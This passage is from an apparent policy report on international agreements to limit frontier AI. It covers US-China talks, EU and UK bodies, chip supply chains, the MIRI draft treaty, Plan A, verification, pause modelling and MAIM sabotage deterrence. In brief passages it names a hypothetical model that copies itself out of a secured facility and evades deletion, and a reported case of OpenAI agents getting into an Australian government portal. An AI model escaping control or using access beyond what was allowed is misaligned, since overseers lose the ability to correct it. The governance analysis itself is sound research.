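Asia Society argues that progress is slow because, in both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models have little authority. In April, the White House pushed out the new head of the main American testing centre after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. China has several technical bodies, but none has clear power to judge frontier risks. Even if the two presidents sincerely agreed on guardrails, they could have nobody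 with both the expertise and the authority to write them. Asia Society expects a set of narrow arrangements to take at least one or two years to build. It sees misuse of AI for nuclear or biological weapons as a promising early topic because neither government wants such abilities to spread. The US energy department has run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers since 2024, so at least one side has the expertise.

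The talks are also fragile because Bessent runs them alongside the trade negotiations, with a small staff. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably fallen since the scandal over Nvidia chips, because the Chinese saw a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom to talk to. Another analyst there expects more retaliation on both sides once the new Congress meets in January. The case that the two governments are serious would be stronger if they published a definition of an incident, if one side sent a warning even though doing so was embarrassing, or if one offered to limit something its own companies want to build.

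### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has gone further than either government in regulating developers. Its AI Act places special duties on companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold many leading models exceed. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents. The risks listed in an accompanying code of practice include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies can follow this code to show that they comply with the law.

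The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, restrict the model or order it off the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The EU therefore has, at least on paper, the kind of binding rule on catastrophic risk that the American and Chinese national governments lack. It is too early to tell how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

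Europe's influence comes from its market. An American company that wants European customers has to satisfy the Commission, and may find it simplest to apply the same safety process everywhere. But the company can also delay its European release, and the Commission can't stop a training run in Texas or Hangzhou. The law also excludes military systems, so it wouldn't restrict a government that secretly developed a dangerous model for its armed forces.

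Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in November 2023, has no comparable legal power. It tests models that companies choose to share and open-weight models that anyone can download. Its results matter because few other public bodies have similar expertise, and because it has examined both American and Chinese models. An agreement between the United States and China would need testers like the institute's, though China might not accept a close American ally as a neutral judge.

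Britain also hosted the meeting where governments came closest to a common statement of the danger. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Later summits paid less attention to safety. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain declined.

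### The United Nations and Russia

The United Nations has so far built forums for discussion and advice. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI, and a yearly dialogue among governments on how to govern it. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States voted against. The panel can publish findings that poorer countries couldn't produce themselves, and those findings might convince governments that doubt the danger. It has no power to inspect companies or issue orders.

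The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. If an AI agreement relied on the Council to punish violations, any of the five could block the punishment, a weakness that Baruch tried to avoid in 1946. China favours a large role for the UN, where developing countries have a voice and Beijing has considerable influence. That preference conflicts with American policy, so the choice of forum could become an obstacle even if the two governments agreed on the limits.

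Russia is far behind in frontier AI. Sanctions keep it from buying advanced chips openly, and it can't manufacture them. It is therefore unlikely to overtake two powers that had agreed to pause, at least while frontier training requires large data centres. But it has skilled hackers who might steal a trained model, and it has little enthusiasm for limits on military AI. In December 2024, it was one of three countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported. Putin met Trump and Xi during the Shenzhen trip, the first meeting among the three, but KJZZ reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Russia still has a reason to care about superintelligence, which might undermine the nuclear deterrent its security depends on.

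### The states that make chips and the tools for making them

No country can make frontier chips alone. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, using Dutch machines that contain German mirrors and an American light source. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and much of the equipment. Governments that wanted to limit the growth of compute could do so by restricting any of these supplies.

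The United States has already persuaded its allies to use some of this power against China. The Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to wider controls on equipment. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would tighten the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. An analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing would probably treat this as a red line, and China has shown that it can retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals that many high-technology industries need.

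An agreement would require these states to report or limit sales to American companies as well as Chinese ones, against the wishes of the ally that protects several of them. The Dutch government could in theory block all sales of ASML's machines on its own, but the United States could put great pressure on it, and chipmakers would keep using the machines they already own. Blocking sales would also not affect existing data centres. The supplier states can therefore slow the growth of compute over several years, but they can't stop a training run that is about to start.

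Inspectors who counted advanced chips would have to begin in Taiwan's factories, but China claims the island as its territory and would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. International nuclear inspectors have worked around a similar problem for decades. They operate in Taiwan under an arrangement that involves the United States, even though Taiwan doesn't belong to their agency. A Chinese attack on the island would be much harder to work around, because it could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips and end any cooperation over them.

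### Who could block or spoil an agreement

Only the United States and China can block a limit on frontier AI simply by refusing, because an agreement that left out either one would restrain little development. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could make an agreement on chips unworkable by refusing to share their sales records, but the two powers together could offer them a lot in return for cooperating. It is hard to see why any of them would refuse if both their main ally and their largest neighbour or customer wanted the records.

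Countries that host data centres are more likely to undermine an agreement after others have signed it. These include the five named in the chip rule and the Gulf states, which have cheap energy and large investment funds. Without developing a frontier model itself, a host country could rent computing power to a company that wanted to escape limits at home, or fail to notice that a customer was using its data centres for that purpose.

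Most other governments, including Britain's, can do little on their own to slow frontier development, whatever they believe about the danger. The EU can do somewhat more, but all of them are exposed. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government portal, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The incident channel agreed in September connects only Washington and Beijing, so Australia would have to hear of the next such case from the company or an ally, or detect it on its own network.

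## Agreements between states that do not trust each other

The United States and China don't need to trust each other to agree on limits, but the terms have to address each government's reason for holding back. Terms that would persuade one hesitant government may be useless with another.

A government that wants limits but can't impose them needs help. Threats from Boral won't work if nobody in Arden's ministries can test a model. Boral could instead lend Arden its testers, run joint tests, and give it time to pass the necessary laws, much as the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries money and ten extra years. A government that will accept limits only if its rival does needs proof that the rival is complying. It will want matching steps, inspections good enough to deter cheating, and the right to resume development if the other side does.

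A government that is unconvinced of the risk may still promise to act if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose two states, Arden and Boral, agree that if independent testers find a model that can copy itself out of a secured facility and avoid deletion for a week, both will halt large training runs within 30 days. A minister who thinks such a model is science fiction should expect never to have to carry out this promise. If he still refuses, he is probably unwilling rather than unconvinced, so the offer also helps distinguish the two. However, the trigger may come too late, or the two governments may argue over the test result while training continues.

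A government that would rather race even if its rival held back needs inducements, such as access to chips or a share of the profits from safe AI. These should come in instalments, because a government has less reason to comply once it has received everything. But inducements also tempt other governments to pretend to be reluctant. Since outsiders often can't tell which explanation is right, an agreement should combine several of these terms.

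### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, has written a full draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

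The draft limits training runs by the number of calculations they take. It bans runs above 10²⁴, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train a new model on even that scale. Companies could keep running the models they have. Other proposals set much higher limits. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, for example, bans runs above 10²⁷.

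The coalition would also locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives governments 120 days to move all such clusters into declared sites.

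The limits on research are the most controversial part. Scher and his co-authors concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing power would stop working without such restrictions. Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for five years, a developer could match today's results with less than half a percent of the calculations, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller clusters. The draft therefore bans or controls work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. It allows research on narrower systems, such as those that diagnose diseases or drive cars.

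According to a post by MIRI, a country that withdraws from the agreement must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. If it later tries to build one, the remaining members can respond with measures ranging from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or destruction of hardware. These terms protect the countries that stay, but they may discourage governments that want a way out from signing.

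### Plan A

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe.

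In *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops new training runs while negotiations continue. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China make their agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040.

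*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a deal in which each country would regulate its own companies and others would check the results, with no single world regulator. Each side would hold switches that could destroy computing hardware its rival built after the deal began, so that neither would gain if the deal collapsed. Countries might also put new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

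| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When governments are willing, possibly in stages | 2029 |
| Training | Nothing above 10²⁴ calculations | A temporary halt, then training under joint rules, then a pause from 2035 |
| Research | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence | Makes frontier companies publish their algorithms |
| Who governs it | A council that begins with the United States and China | Each country regulates its own companies, and its rival checks |
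| End | When superintelligence can be built safely | Development restarts in 2040 |

### What each plan assumes about governments

Scher and his co-authors wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They thought leaders would be willing to agree if they understood the danger. In this report's terms, they consider both governments unconvinced, so their treaty depends on leaders changing their minds, which no treaty can make them do. They would not wait for an agreed trigger before halting, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous and the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system. But they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which require little more than the talks Washington and Beijing are already holding.

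Plan A assumes that the two governments will be convinced by 2029 and will then keep to a complicated arrangement for 11 years, through American presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. The second assumption may be its weakest, given how often new presidents have abandoned agreements. However, Plan A doesn't rely on good faith. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an otherwise critical essay, counts this as its great strength and notes that devices that rival powers install in each other's facilities would enforce the pauses.

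Both plans assume that governments can carry them out. The American department that would probably track chips took months to act on suspected smuggling by Megaspeed, and Chinese local officials have helped factories hide pollution from the central government. Neither plan would work without better-staffed agencies, and both countries could start hiring before they agree on anything.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win at under 10% in its scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader commenting on the group's blog objected that China would gain from the plan even if its secret project failed, because the plan would slow America down. If so, China would also have a reason to keep the agreement going, since cheating would put that gain at risk. The objection better explains why American officials might refuse to sign than why China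 would cheat.

### Verification, step by step

Inspectors would check an agreement like these in five steps, starting with what is easiest to see.

**Declaring compute.** Each government lists its large data centres, the chips in them and what the chips are used for. Computing hardware is a good place to begin because it is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The devices needed to monitor it would initially cost less than ten billion dollars. But if the world has around 20 million advanced AI chips, the remaining 1% is still about 200,000 chips.

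Inspectors compare the chips each state declares with production and sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the main type of AI chip.) Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. New chips are easier to follow because few factories make them, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

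**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors then have to establish that declared chips are running existing models and not training new ones. They can use tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They can also require slow cables between chips, which would prevent most training because chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Such close supervision has precedents in the nuclear industry. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, and the American nuclear regulator keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

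This step gets harder as AI improves, because a model that can do AI research may be dangerous even if nobody trains anything new. Inspectors would then have to monitor what existing models were working on. Scher and his co-authors wrote that, as of August 2025, models did not seem able to advance superintelligence much by doing AI research. In a later paper, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

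**Finding hidden facilities.** A government that wants to cheat won't declare all its data centres, and inspectors who find no secret ones haven't proved that there are none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University, treats this difficulty of proving a negative as one of the main problems of verification.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts. It needs a large water-cooled plant to remove its heat, and the plant looks odd on such a small building. A facility a tenth of that size can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container.

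How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the table's figures are based on the assumption that a secret project would achieve 40% of that speed.

| Computing power of the facility | How visible it is from above | Time to reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
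| 10,000 H100s | Usually visible if nobody hides it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100s | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 H100s | No distinctive sign | 10 months | 800 years |

Satellites alone might therefore be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ calculations for some years, but they can't enforce MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, because a facility too small to recognise in satellite images could reach it in a month. This helps explain why MIRI wants to monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100s, since a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach that limit. Governments would have to use sales records, informants and spies to find the clusters that satellites miss.

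The figure of 10,000 H100s rests on a single open-source study, whose image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all those below it in a small sample. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They didn't examine the legal obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

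Restrictions on research are the hardest part of an agreement to verify. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models on fewer than eight H100 chips, and he knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. He lists 28 measures that might help, including rewards for informants, interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies, and software that searches a company's code for forbidden work.

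Frontier AI research is easier to restrict because probably only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it, and they usually need much more computing power to test whether a promising idea works at a larger scale. Making the research illegal would also deter most of the people and companies now doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

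Plan A is meant to avoid this problem by making the research public, which would leave companies with less to hide. But a secret project could use everything they published. The plan's defense is that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open ones. This is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but it doesn't apply to the pause from 2035 to 2040, when they will have stopped. *A short summary of AI 2040* accepts that a secret project is more likely to succeed the longer the pause lasts.

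### What inspectors might learn

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this need for inspection is the main reason arms control is so rare. A state will sign only if it can see enough of its rival's activities to be sure the rival is complying. But what its inspectors see may also help it attack or overtake the rival. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, they can't agree, even though both would be better off with fewer weapons.

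One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had given up most of its forbidden weapons but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. It had some reason to, because American intelligence was using the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed some of those services. So a state may refuse inspections because it is cheating or because it fears how inspectors will use what they learn, and outsiders can easily confuse the two motives.

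AI inspections could expose at least three kinds of secret. An inspector who reads training code may learn how to build a better model. An inspector with access to a company's computers might steal the model itself. An inspector who knows where a country's chips are, and how their power supply works, can tell an air force what to bomb. MIRI's draft may increase this last danger, because it requires governments to gather their chips in a few places.

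Verification can reduce the conflict but not remove it. Satellites already show the largest data centres, so declaring them reveals little. Automated checks of a company's code could be limited to reporting whether they found a violation. The MIRI draft would allow lighter monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do it there. Under Plan A, secret algorithms would no longer be a reason to refuse inspections, but each country would first have to agree to give its secrets up. The United States has more secrets to lose, so agreeing would probably be harder for it than for China.

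### How growing compute puts a time limit on a pause

Suppose the inspections work well enough for a pause to begin. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long the pause could last if companies kept adding chips during it.

His model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and this learning at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down and takes 12 months to catch up rather than six.

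Now suppose both countries pause but the follower plans to cheat. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner, although the gap in capability is the same. A project that starts when the pause begins needs 12 months to catch up, one that starts a year later needs 8.61 months, and one that starts two years later needs 5.74 months. The leader has only that long to respond, and the time available shrinks even while both countries comply.

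A shorter window requires more frequent inspections to deter cheating. In Gan's example, joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and a race 1.0. If inspectors would uncover a secret project *m* times a month on average, a project that needs *w* months escapes them with probability e^(−*mw*). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5

which means that *mw* must be at least 0.383. But inspections cost each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race, so *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this figure gives a minimum window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months. From then on, inspections good enough to deter cheating cost more than the agreement is worth.

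| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

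Safety research makes joint restraint safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries have more to lose by cheating and are willing to pay more for inspections. The figure for cheaper inspections depends on the pause's planned length of 36 months, because a secret project started after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Gan assumed these inputs rather than estimating them. He says the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's own judgments. The dates are very sensitive to such choices. His example uses lower risks of catastrophe than the scenario behind the model, in which unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's own risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before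 month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. If he lowers the 75% to 25%, cooperation becomes impossible almost immediately, because the countries gain too little from it to justify the inspections. The model therefore doesn't support telling negotiators that a pause can last 19 months.

Gan also assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes it. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats throughout the 36 months passes the paused leader and still loses the race to the most advanced systems, because the leader does faster research once it restarts. If only the final result matters, cheating by the follower is less of a threat than the dates suggest.

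Deterring cheating is also a low standard. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching a secret project in time to deter cheating, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. To reduce that to one in ten, inspectors would have to make about six times as many findings a month. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that fears a reckless rival, or thinks a single successful breakout could kill everyone, would find the inspections in Gan's example inadequate. The model also includes the money spent on inspections but not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

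The most useful result is that a pause becomes less stable as computing power grows. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly argues that new chips could cause a faster and more dangerous takeoff when the pause ends. In Gan's model, if computing power stopped growing, the catch-up time would stop shrinking during the pause, so the pause could continue. Limits on chip production could therefore help a long agreement last as much as better inspections would. MIRI's draft bans better chips but lets factories keep making existing designs so that people can keep using AI. Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any period in the table, so the switches that would let each side destroy the other's new hardware are important to it.

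Offering chips to a reluctant China might persuade it to sign an agreement, but the extra chips could also help it catch up with the United States faster if it cheated. The United States could reduce this risk by supplying the chips only to monitored data centres, or by letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad.

### Who ends the pause, and who leaves

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has asked supporters of a pause who would decide when it ends and what would stop investors and researchers from moving to countries that haven't joined.

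MIRI's draft doesn't fully settle who would decide when to lift the limits. It suggests lifting them once researchers have a record of several years of solving safety problems, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. Someone has to judge whether these conditions have been met, and the draft gives authority to a council that begins with only the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, so either might be able to prolong the pause indefinitely. The related version on the book's website has a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority. This would prevent one country from blocking a decision, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China letting 13 other governments decide when it can resume.

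Past treaties are not much help. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly explain how a single state can leave. Finke compares several ways to end or relax limits on AI:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers could prepare to sprint as soon as the limits expire, and the danger might not have passed.
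- An expert council could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may disagree with its assessment or with how it weighs extinction against unemployment, and may not want to be bound by it.
- A right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances protects each government's freedom, but other members may dispute whether the circumstances are extraordinary enough.

He recommends a combination in which the pause would last for a fixed period and a new organisation, created at the start, would use that time to specify what has to be true before development can safely resume. Governments could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This answers part of Ball's question, because the parties would agree on who sets the conditions before knowing which side the decision would favour. But they would still have to agree on who runs the organisation, and companies with billions of dollars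 at stake would try to influence it.

Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, compared with MIRI's 12. He imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and members would want to be free to respond before the newcomer was ready. MIRI worries more about members that leave to race. Four months seems more realistic, because a great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to spend a year helping to dismantle its own data centres. If the notice period were too long, that country might cheat in secret instead, leaving its rival with no warning.

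Ball is right that companies and their investors would try to leave, since a company that can't train new models in California has an obvious reason to look for a country where it can. MIRI replies that money is of little use without chips. If the coalition included the countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment, a company that moved outside it couldn't buy more chips, and the ones it took along would wear out and become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so the company would lose most of its customers.

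This works well once an agreement is in force, but less well during negotiations. Companies would expect the limits and could ship chips to the Gulf or south-east Asia before inspectors counted them. The governments would need to freeze chip exports when talks began, or persuade the countries that already host large data centres to join at the start. MIRI considers it vital that countries with many advanced chips join, and would use trade and access to AI to persuade them. Its proposal would also let members sabotage dangerous projects outside the coalition, which creates other problems.

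Researchers are harder to control than chips. Under MIRI's proposal, the ban on forbidden research would apply to citizens of member states wherever they live, so an engineer who emigrated to continue the work would risk arrest. MIRI would also pay former AI developers to do safer research. In 1994, the United States, Russia and others opened a centre in Moscow that did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists, to keep them from selling their skills to other countries. Matching what leading AI researchers now earn would cost far more, though probably much less than the industry spends on data centres.

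An émigré without access to many chips couldn't train a frontier model, but could still work on algorithms that would let someone else train one with fewer. Emigration is therefore a bigger threat to the limits on research than to the limits on training. The limits on research are also the part of the plan that conflicts most with the principles of a free society, because they would make it a crime to teach or publish certain ideas. In 1979, the American government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. American courts have therefore never settled whether the government may stop people from publishing nuclear secrets they discovered privately. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question about ideas that thousands of people already know.

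## Deterrence and coercion where agreement is judged impossible

A government may conclude that its rival would reject any limit on AI, or would sign one and cheat. It can then try to stay so far ahead that the rival can't catch up, threaten to sabotage the rival's projects, attack them, or join an alliance that forces other states to comply. These strategies don't require the rival's consent, but each works only if the rival reacts in a particular way.

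### Staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for speed in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. He wanted American laboratories to guard their secrets as closely as weapons designers do, and he expected the government to eventually take over AGI development. He proposed offering China a deal once it could see that it was losing, partly to prevent a desperate attack on the American effort.

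Four months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed a similar strategy, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

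Both authors expected China to give in once it had clearly lost, so they must have thought it would respond to incentives. Their plans also depended on China staying behind for long enough and not attacking while it still could.

Advocates of this strategy rely on export controls to keep China behind. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help build better ones. Theft could undo such a lead, and Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal a trained American model if it wanted to. But running a stolen model requires chips, and Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a chip shortage might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. Chip controls may therefore protect a lead better than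 secrecy does.

The controls also give Chinese engineers a reason to build models that need fewer chips. DeepSeek's engineers designed their 2024 model around the limits of the weaker chips they could buy. Delaney reports that, among influential people, more in China than in the United States doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence, and that China might look for designs that need less computing power. If it found one, the controls would have encouraged a discovery that made them useless. The controls give the leader more time, so their value depends on how the leader uses it.

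In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave a new answer to that question. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. In his view, the lead over China would now give democracies room to slow down.

His view of China had softened only slightly since January, when he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop. He left international cooperation until last and wanted to keep the lead over China in case it refused to cooperate. He again expected China to negotiate while behind, as he had in 2024.

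In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a reader who defended the sabotage strategy argued that a state's security depends on the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than on how capable either system is. If so, every measure that widens the gap gives the country behind a stronger reason to attack.

### The sabotage strategy

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set out this strategy in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that no major power would stand by while a rival built an AI that could dominate it. A threatened state would first interfere secretly with training runs and might eventually destroy data centres. If each side expects this, neither should try to dominate the other. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,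 or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In a TIME essay, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predict that MAIM will become the default as countries recognise the possibility.

The name MAIM suggests a closer likeness to nuclear deterrence than its proponents intend. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state that practises MAIM strikes before its rival's project succeeds. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it does not know who is responsible.

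The strategy requires a state to be able to see its rival's project and recognise when it becomes dangerous. Sabotage must also work, the rival must believe the threat, and the attacks must not grow into a general war.

### Seeing the project and knowing when to act

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to monitor each other's progress than the MAIM paper acknowledges. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a government might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites. Even if other states could see the project, they might misjudge what the AI could do.

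David Abecassis raises a further problem in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The MAIM paper says that states can demand inspections by threatening sabotage, instead of relying on spies alone. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it couldn't detect without those inspections. It would have to threaten other targets, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis can't think of a precedent for such blackmail, and governments would have good reason to resist it.

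Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and that most AI laboratories have lax security. Frontier data centres are also too large, and give off too much heat, for a state to put them underground easily. This is a good answer for the largest sites, which satellites can find. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design a better AI, so the strategy depends heavily on spies.

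According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MAIM also requires laboratories' security to be strong enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere. Delaney accepts that supporters of MAIM should therefore not want laboratories to reach the highest level of security. Aschenbrenner wanted them to reach it, so a government can't fully pursue both strategies.

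Even a state that can see everything its rivals are doing has to decide when to act. Hendrycks suggests acting when thousands of AIs begin to do AI research without human help. Abecassis thinks this would leave almost no margin for error, because the AIs might improve too fast for anyone to respond. A rival could approach that threshold so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. A better programming model may also speed up AI research even if nobody built it for that purpose. Even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do or how much they can improve it after training.

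Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most forecasts, such a process would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. They add that a minor act of sabotage would serve as a warning if talks failed to make the limits clear.

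Vague limits work best when both sides regard the act as hostile. Both sides would see shutting down a country's electricity grid as an attack, but AI companies try to speed up their own research every day. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of AI improving AI were arguably already visible, given how much engineers rely on AI to write code. If they are right, companies are gradually moving towards Hendrycks' line, as Abecassis expected.

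Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Other states could detect a breach more easily and would have more time to respond. But this line would also prevent much harmless AI, and a government willing to accept it would probably accept many of the terms of a treaty too.

### Whether sabotage would work

A saboteur who corrupts a training run may gain little, because developers track a model's performance closely and can restore the last good copy. Malicious software can destroy machines, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges, but Abecassis cites an estimate that it damaged only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips of different types, in different companies' buildings, would be harder to hit all at once. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each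 other constantly, and both kept making progress.

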